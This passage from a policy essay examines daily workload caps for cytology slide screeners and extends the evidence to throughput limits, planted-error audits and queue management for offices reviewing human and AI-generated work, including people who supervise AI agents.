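Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*. Three screeners with different levels of experience read 9,667 slides using the ThinPrep system. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to go about 15% faster still. Colleagues re-screened every slide. A team led by Levi used the same design with three screeners and the FocalPoint machine. The table compares the first and last phases, and its bottom row applies the half-slide rule to the published figures.

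| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fast | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Examined in full | 25% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% | 1% | 6.9% |
| Daily total under the half-slide rule | 66 | 83 | 67 | 79 |

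(The two studies used different thresholds for a missed slide, so those percentages are comparable only within each study.)

In the fast phase of the ThinPrep study, the screeners averaged 83 slides in 6.7 hours of screening a day, just under the legal maximum of 84 for that many hours. Detection therefore seems to have fallen when they worked at about the fastest pace the law allows.

The screeners' accounts help explain the drop. The researchers had told them that the faster pace was not a quota, but they treated it as one, and two used timers. They ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

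The evidence has weaknesses. Only six screeners took part in the two studies, and Elsheikh was an author of both. The ThinPrep screeners knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful. The rise in missed slides in that study, from 11 to 21, could also be due to chance (p = 0.08). Re-screening probably finds only about 30% of misses, so the true numbers would be higher.

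The ThinPrep paper's figures for the fast phase also conflict. The individual results add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%, but the summary lists 300, which would be 9.7%. Neither matches the published 8.3%. The fall from 10.4% is still statistically significant with 267 abnormal slides, but not with 300. The FocalPoint result makes a real decline more likely.

Elsheikh (2015), a review of earlier studies, similarly reports that the ThinPrep machine helped screeners find more high-grade changes at 60 to 103 slides a day, counting every slide as one, but not at higher speeds.

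In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day under the half-slide rule, which is 100 actual slides if they examine 20% in full. It also recommended at most seven hours of screening a day and full examination of at least 15% of slides, so that people could not speed up simply by looking less. Other major professional societies endorsed the recommendations, but the federal maximum, counted the same way, is still 100.

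### Did the cap itself prevent missed cancers?

No study cited here isolates the effect of the cap. The same law also required certification, re-screening and tests of screeners' skill, and laboratories later adopted better slide preparation, imaging machines and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Regulators also closed ten cytology laboratories as threats to public health between 1992 and 1994, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Closing the worst laboratories could have prevented missed cancers even without a cap.

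The cap also seems to have little direct effect on most laboratories. Birdsong (2012) cites a survey in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported fewer than about 70 slides a day per screener, and only three reported more than 90. But New York had its own stricter limit, and few large commercial laboratories, where a cap would probably matter most, took part in a separate national survey.

Moriarty considered workload limits one of the main reasons that screening had improved since 1988, and much more effective than testing screeners' skill. This is an informed opinion rather than a measured result. Still, a screener with a quota of 200 slides had at most 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, and the cap of 100 doubled that time. The extra time very likely prevented some missed cancers at the fastest laboratories. At laboratories already well under 100, the other reforms probably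 mattered more.

A proposed change in New York could provide better evidence. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health proposed in *Specialty Requirements by Category* to raise the state's limit for cervical slides from 80 a day to the federal limit of 100. Supervisors can already allow accurate screeners to examine up to 96. If the state adopts the change, researchers could compare how many earlier misses laboratories find in New York and in other states, before and after it takes effect.

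### What the cap costs

A laboratory with 2,600 tests a day needs 13 screeners if each reads 200 slides by hand, and 26 if each reads 100. Laboratories are short of trained screeners. Opponents of the 1988 law argued that its quality rules would raise the price of a Pap test and keep vulnerable women from having one, according to *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992). The objection is serious because careful screening doesn't help a woman who never has the test.

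Some countries accept a higher cost per slide by setting lower daily limits. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the UK.

A single limit also doesn't suit every screener or every type of sample. Some laboratory directors told inspectors that 100 slides is too many for anyone, while others thought certain screeners work better at a faster pace. Moriarty pointed out that the same cap covers samples from other parts of the body, which can be much quicker to read. In a comment to federal advisers, Gill (2012), a consultant on cell screening, wrote that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but changing the number alone was not enough.

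### Why inspectors can enforce it

Slides are easier to count than most things people review, but regulators still took seven years after the first machine to settle on how to count them. Laboratories need a federal certificate and may use only qualified screeners. They must record how many slides each person examines each day and how many hours it takes, including work elsewhere. Disability judges' cases were also easy to count, but the cap on them did not include a minimum time.

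When inspectors find that someone went over the limit, the laboratory must re-screen everything that person read that day. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory discover a violation itself. Staff checked that nobody had exceeded 100 slides but often forgot to check the hours. Moriarty had heard rumours of employers who told screeners to stay until they had finished 200 machine-assisted slides. This could make the day much longer while keeping the hourly pace within the limit, so the records might not show the pressure.

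Laboratories keep old slides, so after a new diagnosis they can also check whether someone missed warning signs years earlier. An immigration appeal or an approved pull request rarely gets such a clear second test. But the laboratory learns nothing if the patient never returns or has her next test elsewhere. Elsheikh and a colleague therefore proposed planting known abnormal slides among routine ones, as CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes. Like seeded errors, these slides would measure how often screeners catch abnormalities, without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

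### AI-assisted digital slides

In January 2024 the FDA authorised a system from Hologic, which makes ThinPrep, that photographs the entire slide and uses AI to select cells. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024), the system shows the screener 30 images, with another 30 available, from a sample of 5,000 to 100,000 cells. The screener must look at the whole gallery, and at the glass slide if still unsure.

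Hologic (2024) tested the system on 1,994 slides at four laboratories. Screeners and pathologists using it identified 81.5% of slides with high-grade changes or cancer, compared with 74.0% by microscope alone. They also wrongly put 5.2% of the other slides in that category, compared with 2.8% by microscope. At one laboratory, detection of abnormal slides of any grade fell from 93% by microscope to 88% with the system. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, so the trial did not test how well people stay alert when abnormal slides are rare.

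After the Texas laboratory began using the system, the average number of cases per screener rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day. Four of the eight regular screeners averaged more than 117, which is legal only if many of those slides counted as less than one toward the limit. The share of results that were abnormal rose slightly, and Weatherhead and colleagues, one of whom works for Hologic, concluded that the faster pace had not reduced accuracy. But they did not check the results against biopsies, so some of the additional findings may be false alarms, and they did not report how many abnormal slides the screeners missed at the new pace.

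The federal regulation sets no separate cap for AI-assisted reading. Laboratories must stay within the general limit and follow the manufacturer's instructions, which tell supervisors to set a limit for each user. New York also requires supervisors to reassess users every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device.

Digital slides can be viewed anywhere, but the 1988 law requires screening to take place on the premises of a certified laboratory. Regulators relaxed this rule during the pandemic, then announced in September 2025 that they had no legal authority to make the exception permanent, as ASCP's *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025) explains. Since March 2026, anyone who reads these slides elsewhere has needed a separate certificate for that location. Pathology department leaders object that this could make care less accessible and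 less efficient, CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026) reports.

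## Setting a limit on throughput

US officials set a limit of 100 slides a day without scientific backing. An office can choose a better limit by measuring the workload at which its own reviewers start to miss more errors. It also has to decide which stage to limit and what to do with work above the limit.

### Production, admission and load

A production limit restricts how much work is produced for review. A company might cap how many AI agents each developer runs, and arXiv and STOC cap how many papers a person may submit. Such limits reduce V in the condition V × L ≤ C. They work best when one organisation controls both the producers and the reviewers. Otherwise, more people can submit, or the same people can pack more into each submission, which raises L without changing V.

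An admission limit restricts how much work enters review in a given period, but not how much people produce. Work over the limit waits, goes back to the sender, or takes effect without full review.

A load limit, such as the slide limit, restricts how much work one reviewer may handle. It protects the time each item gets, but on its own it leaves the excess work waiting in a queue. Managers who have to clear that queue then have a reason to raise the limit or evade it.

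All three require the office to know its review capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the bottleneck is often a small group of senior reviewers or specialists, not the whole team. An office that counts everyone's hours will probably set its limit too high.

### Finding where detection starts to fall

Naito proposes a method that uses records many offices already keep:

1. For each type of task, record each reviewer's daily workload and any errors that surface later, such as missed defects, wrong approvals and reversals.
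2. Plot the error rate against the workload.
3. Hold the workload safely below the point where the error rate begins to rise.
4. Plant known errors from time to time to check that detection has not slipped.

For *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024), Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues carried out the first two steps at a US teaching hospital, where 16 specialists read CT and MRI scans, mainly of the brain and spine. On every shift, a computer gave each specialist three randomly chosen scans to check, and colleagues reviewed any disagreement. These checks and a review of amended reports found 643 errors between 2014 and 2020, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans.

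| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more (few shifts) | 2.07 |

The error rate was only 1.34 on shifts of 19 scans or fewer. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. They write that a limit of 19 could cut errors by 57%, but the drop in their figures, from 2.36 to 1.34, is 43%.

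The data support a limit better than they support that particular number. The researchers tried many ways of dividing the shifts and kept the one that separated the error rates most clearly. This method produces a cut-off even if errors rise smoothly with every extra scan. They also did not adjust for shift length, which ranged from six to twelve hours. National guidelines also set different limits. The British one, which Ivanovic and colleagues cite, allows up to six scans an hour, or 54 in nine hours, and the Japanese one allows four an hour.

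An office that repeats this exercise should plot errors per item. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reports another analysis from the same group, in which radiologists read an average of 46.58 scans on shifts with an error and 34.09 on shifts without one. This gap is not strong evidence that heavier workloads raise the error rate, because a longer list gives more chances for an error even if the risk per scan never changes. That effect alone would produce the whole gap if the number of scans per shift had a standard deviation of about 21. A second Health Imaging article, on 2.9 million examinations, reports that major errors became more common from about the ninth hour of a shift, which suggests limiting hours as well as items.

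The curve also differs between jobs. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who double their reading speed make 25% more errors of omission. But *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, a study of a Chinese hospital, found no close link between doctors' workload and their error rate. Longer prescriptions seemed to matter more. These doctors were producing work rather than reviewing it, but the result suggests that a limit set for one profession may not suit another.

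Busy days also differ from quiet ones in ways that records may not capture. A stronger test would randomly assign reviewers to lighter and heavier loads for a few weeks.

Suppose the office in the invented example does this. It has 300 reviewer hours a week and 750 items, of which 75 are wrong. It finds that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong items when they spend at least 45 minutes on each item, but only 50% when they spend 24 minutes. At 45 minutes each, the reviewers can check 400 items.

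There may be no such safe point. If each minute of checking removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, detection has already fallen to about 63% at 45 minutes. Setting the limit then means deciding how many errors to accept.

### Planting errors in practice

Real errors are often too rare for an office to measure how well reviewers catch them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Planting errors solves this if the office plants enough of them.

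If the invented office plants five errors a week, reviewing them takes less than four hours. After 20 weeks it has 100 results and knows the detection rate to within about eight percentage points. It would notice a fall from 80% to 50% within about two months. Distinguishing 80% from 75% would take around 1,000 planted errors, or four years at that pace.

An office could copy the design of *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems on scientific papers. The study used four versions of each paper. One was clean, to count false alarms. The other three each contained four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the citations and one of a general kind. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Spreading the 12 errors over three copies kept each copy fairly realistic.

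Reid and colleagues suggest combining planted errors with blind re-review. Someone with ample time looks for problems in past cases, and the office then checks how many of them its reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference shows what reviewers miss at that load. Re-review also covers mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

An average detection rate can also hide large differences. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer checked either nothing or everything in almost every draft, although the average across drafts followed a smooth curve. An office should therefore plot each reviewer's results as well as the team's.

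### The other 350 items

With a limit of 400, the office still has to do something with 350 items a week.

| What happens to the other 350 | Wrong items that eventually take effect, from one week's output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit: all 750 get 24 minutes | 37.5 | Many errors get through |
| They wait for a full review | 15 | The queue grows by 350 a week |
| The office refuses them unread | 8 | It turns away 315 sound items |
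| They take effect automatically, chosen at random | 43 | 35 errors get no review at all |
| They take effect automatically, chosen as low-risk | 27 | The office depends on its risk signs |

The last row assumes that warning signs direct 80% of the wrong items to the reviewers.

Letting items wait works for a temporary surge. If output stays at 750 for four weeks and then returns to 250, the queue peaks at 1,400 items and disappears a little over nine weeks later. If the surge never ends, the queue reaches 18,200 items after a year, and a new item waits more than ten months.

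Refusal works when the sender can easily try again or do without. A developer can shelve a minor code change, and nothing is lost when an AI agent stops. But refusing an asylum claim unread would be indefensible. Refusal also may not reduce the load if everyone resubmits the following week.

Deciding some items automatically beats a thin review of everything only if, as before, reviewers get more than about 63% of the wrong items. If they have room for 400 items, random choice already sends them 53% of the wrong ones, so even a modest warning sign is enough to pass that threshold.

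The office would still need to audit a sample of the automatic decisions in case the warning signs stop working. Checking 20 a week takes 15 hours, which leaves time for 20 fewer full reviews. Over 13 weeks, the auditors would find about nine errors if the signs worked as assumed, and about 21 if they had become useless. This is too slow for irreversible decisions, because the audit would mostly measure damage already done.

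### Why Naito thinks hiring cannot keep up

Naito calls V × L the supervisory load, W. He assumes that it grows at a compound rate g, while recruitment adds a fixed amount of capacity each year, equal to a fraction a of the original staff:

W(t) = W₀(1 + g)^t

C(t) = C₀(1 + at)

If s is the initial ratio of capacity to load, C₀/W₀, the load first exceeds capacity at the time t* that satisfies

t* = [ln(s) + ln(1 + at*)] / ln(1 + g)

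The time before the load exceeds review capacity grows only with the logarithm of capacity. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays that point by ln(2)/ln(1.3), or 2.6 years. A one-time 95% cut in the load would delay it by only 11.4 years. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs and hires another 10% of its original staff each year runs out after 3.9 years, instead of 2.6 without the hiring.

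Slower growth has a larger effect because it changes the denominator. If growth falls from 30% to 15%, the same spare capacity lasts 5 years without any hiring.

The mathematics is simple and correct, so the argument depends on whether the load compounds. Submissions to arXiv grew by about 40% a year between September 2024 and September 2026, but by about 10% a year over the previous eight years. Japan's surge in patent filings lasted one month. Thirty percent growth seems plausible for a few years in some fields, but nobody knows how long it would last. Naito accepts that capacity can keep up if it compounds as fast as the load, though he doubts an office could train people that quickly. He also accepts that the argument loses its force if software can verify a growing share of the output.

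### Naito's proposed cap

Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, caps the hours reviewers spend in a period, for example at 100 a week. They take items in order, review each to the required depth, and carry unfinished work into the next week. An unexpectedly long item uses more of the 100 hours but does not shorten the review of the next one.

The cap protects reviewers from overload whatever arrives, but it cannot keep the queue short. Naito therefore adds two controls on admission. The first is a limit on submissions per person, with verified identities. The second is a score that estimates how much work an item will cause, from features that a computer can count:

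S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a feature, such as the number of claims in a patent application, divided by the median for that field. The weights w reflect how much each feature adds to review time. If every weight is 1, an application with twice the usual number of claims and three times the usual length scores 6. A short reference list would not lower the score.

Anyone who exceeds the allowance or the score threshold must wait at an office, with proof of identity, before their item can enter the queue. If the base wait were two hours, an item that scored eight times the threshold would require a wait of sixteen hours. Naito offers this only to prove that such a gate can work without judging content, and does not recommend it as it stands.

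No institution has tried the whole design, and Naito collected no data. He simulated it 100,000 times with values drawn from assumed ranges. In the median run, load exceeded capacity after five years with extra staff alone and after eight with the submission limit and score. But if the score halves the load at first and people learn to evade it completely within five years, the design fails sooner than extra staff alone would in 31% of runs and lasts longer in only 20%. Naito thinks language models might make the score ineffective within a year or two, because they can rewrite a document to fit almost any set of counts.

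The cap on hours and the submission limit are more convincing than the score. Naito himself would introduce them first and add the score only if submissions became heavier. Even under the full design, half of the demand exceeds capacity in year ten of the median run.

### Load thresholds for people who supervise AI agents

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government on systems of several AI agents, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per period for each reviewer at each level of risk. For example, a reviewer with 30 hours a week might review 20 high-risk actions at an hour each and 40 medium-risk ones at 15 minutes each.

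The organisation would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each request, how often they escalate or overrule, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the threshold, the organisation must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Reviewers need the power to stop an agent and undo its actions. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people to make themselves, so they keep their skills.

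The report proposes no figures for these thresholds, so each organisation would have to work out its own. Agents are still one of the easiest places to introduce a limit, because software can enforce it automatically and pausing an agent does it no harm. A pause may harm the people waiting for the agent's work if it handles something urgent, such as a security breach.

### Alternatives to a limit

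Hiring more staff is the most direct alternative. The invented office would need 562.5 hours a week to give all 750 items 45 minutes each, which means adding nearly nine reviewers to its ten. Hiring probably helped Social Security reduce its backlog, but the Home Office's hurried recruitment seems to have lowered quality. New staff also help less if they produce work as well as review it, as they do at the company that doubled its code output.

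Risk-based triage sends only doubtful items to people. Its success depends on how well the system identifies those items, which can vary even between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For 750 items, that would be 294 reviews for the first system and 222 for the second.

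Triage also has a limit. If 450 of the 750 items are too risky to automate and the office can review only 400, no sorting rule will help. Wang and Rachev conclude that only more reviewers or less incoming work can then solve the problem. People also have more to review when an AI system becomes temporarily less reliable. Suppose 350 items need review in a normal week and 600 in a bad one. Over time, the office can keep up if one week in ten is bad (an average of 375 items a week), but not if one in four is (412.5).

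The evidence for AI reviewers is much stronger than it was a year ago. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

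If an AI reviewer in the invented office flagged 71% of the wrong items and 10% of the sound ones, people could examine every flagged item and still have time for 279 others. About 25 wrong items would get through, compared with 37.5 if people reviewed everything thinly. Even if the AI flagged half of the sound items, only about 32 wrong ones would get through. These figures assume that people catch 80% of the wrong items they examine, flagged or not, so the office still has to make sure people keep their 45 minutes.

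AI reviewers can also check too little. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one figure per draft, and all of them when it could look up nine. But paying for more computing is usually easier than finding more hours of human review.

Naito objects that a person who approves work based on an AI check has certified something that nobody verified. This is a strong point about who should answer for a mistake but a weak one about accuracy, because an office can plant errors to measure an AI reviewer's detection rate without re-checking every result.

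Fees make people pay for the review time they use, and patent offices already charge them. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth, the US office charges for each claim after the twentieth, and Japan adds 4,000 yen per claim to its examination fee. Charging by the claim makes some sense, because Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European applications in which those with more claims took longer to examine.

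Fees change behaviour, but not always in the intended way. After Europe introduced its charge for excess claims in 2008, patent applicants filed fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection. Where patent offices charge for claims but almost nothing for length, applications have grown longer for two decades. Advisers also tell clients to combine several versions of an invention in one claim. The richest applicants can also pay the fees most easily.

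Compulsory waiting treats rich and poor somewhat more equally, since everyone has the same number of hours. But people can hire others to wait, and the burden is heaviest for those who are disabled, poor or far from an office. Waiting mainly deters low-value bulk submissions. In Naito's example, a submission is worth 10,000, an hour of waiting costs 30, and the score doubles the base wait. The base wait would then have to exceed 166 hours to deter the applicant.

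### Objections to limits

#### Delay harms people

Some disability claimants die while they wait for a decision, so a limit can do serious harm. In the invented four-week surge, holding back the excess cases prevents 90 errors but causes about 9,300 weeks of waiting, or roughly 100 weeks for each error prevented. That delay is worth accepting if an error means a dangerous drug on the market, but not if it means a small overpayment that the office can recover later. Urgent cases need a separate queue either way. Naito replies that overloaded offices already ration review by examining items less closely, without admitting it. He is right, but a hurried review may still be better for the applicant than a year's wait.

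#### People will game the limit

The response to patent claim fees shows that applicants adapt to whatever an office counts. A cap on reviewers' hours is harder to game than a cap on items, because a denser document uses up more of the cap. But applicants can still make their documents denser, so the queue may still grow. Managers can also game a limit, such as by recording fewer hours than people worked. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors while their recorded load stayed the same, that would help to reveal the underreporting.

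#### Competitors may not slow down

This matters little to a court or a benefits agency, which has no rivals, but more to companies, and to patent offices if applicants can file elsewhere. Naito does not solve the problem of coordination between institutions. A legal limit on a whole industry avoids this problem within one country, as the slide limit did for American laboratories.

A company could write considerably less code and still ship almost as much if review or another human task is already holding back releases, as it may have been for the GitHub developers who adopted AI.

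#### Limits may be unlawful

In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that entitled applicants to no more than 25 claims, of which five could be independent (not built on another claim). Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009, but it still charges for extra claims. Limits on access to courts would be even harder to justify, because people have a right to a hearing.

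Limiting each reviewer's load is legally simpler, since it does not stop anyone from filing. But the resulting delay could break other rules. International law requires patent offices to decide within a reasonable period, and many courts have a similar duty. Naito would let everyone keep their original filing date, so that they do not lose priority over a rival inventor or miss a deadline to sue because of the wait.

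#### Lightly reviewed AI output may beat slow human work

Before the surge, 2% of the invented office's items were still wrong after review. Suppose AI drafts improve until only 3% are wrong, and a quick check catches 40% of those. Then 1.8% would still be wrong after review. The office would handle three times as many items with a slightly lower error rate, so a strict limit would only make people wait.

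Naito answers that where errors do severe harm, the total number of failures matters, not the rate. Here the total would rise from 5 a week to 13.5. But that count leaves out the benefit of 500 more decisions. The extra errors may well be worth accepting if those decisions go to people who would otherwise still be waiting, but probably not if they concern speculative patents.

This objection will become harder to dismiss as AI improves. *Radiologist burnout* cites studies in which AI could replace radiologists at reading screening mammograms, and even outperform them. An office can test the claim by having experts compare lightly reviewed AI work with fully reviewed human work, without knowing which is which. If the AI work is better, the office should raise or remove the limit. The office would still need regular audits, because one fault in an AI system can affect thousands of decisions,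 as Michigan's averaging of wages did.
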